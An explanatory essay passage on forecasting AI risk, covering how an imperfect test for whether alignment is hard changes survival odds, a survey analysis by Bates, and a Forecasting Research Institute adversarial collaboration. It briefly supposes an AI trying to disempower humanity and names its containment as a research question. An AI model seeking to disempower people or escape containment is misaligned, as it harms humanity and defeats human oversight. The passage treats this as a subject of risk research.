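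Such a test is valuable even if it is imperfect. Suppose people run one now that detects a hard world 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The overall chance of survival would be 72 percent, compared with 78 percent for a perfect test. But if the test raises no alarm, there would still be a 17 percent chance that alignment is hard.

Bates looked for the questions that best separate safe worlds from dangerous ones, and recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower humanity. Experts also differed most from the other respondents on this question. However, the analysis shows only which answers went with low forecasts in the survey, so it is a guide to where people disagree and not evidence about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute studied disagreement more directly in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, bringing together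 22 forecasters and subject experts with opposing views of the risk over the next century.

What the worlds represent also matters. One of Bates's commenters imagined a survey result that implies a three-in-four chance that building safe AI is hopeless. If that figure describes a fixed fact about alignment, safety work may achieve little in any world. But it might describe the chance that careless developers get access to the technology, a chance governments could reduce. We should therefore divide the possibilities by things we can't change, and ask what our actions would do in each.

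Learning early whether alignment is hard helps only if people can act on the answer. If the restrictions in the example could cut the hazard only from 10 to 8 percent a year, learning today that alignment is hard would raise the overall chance of surviving fifty years by about half a percentage point.
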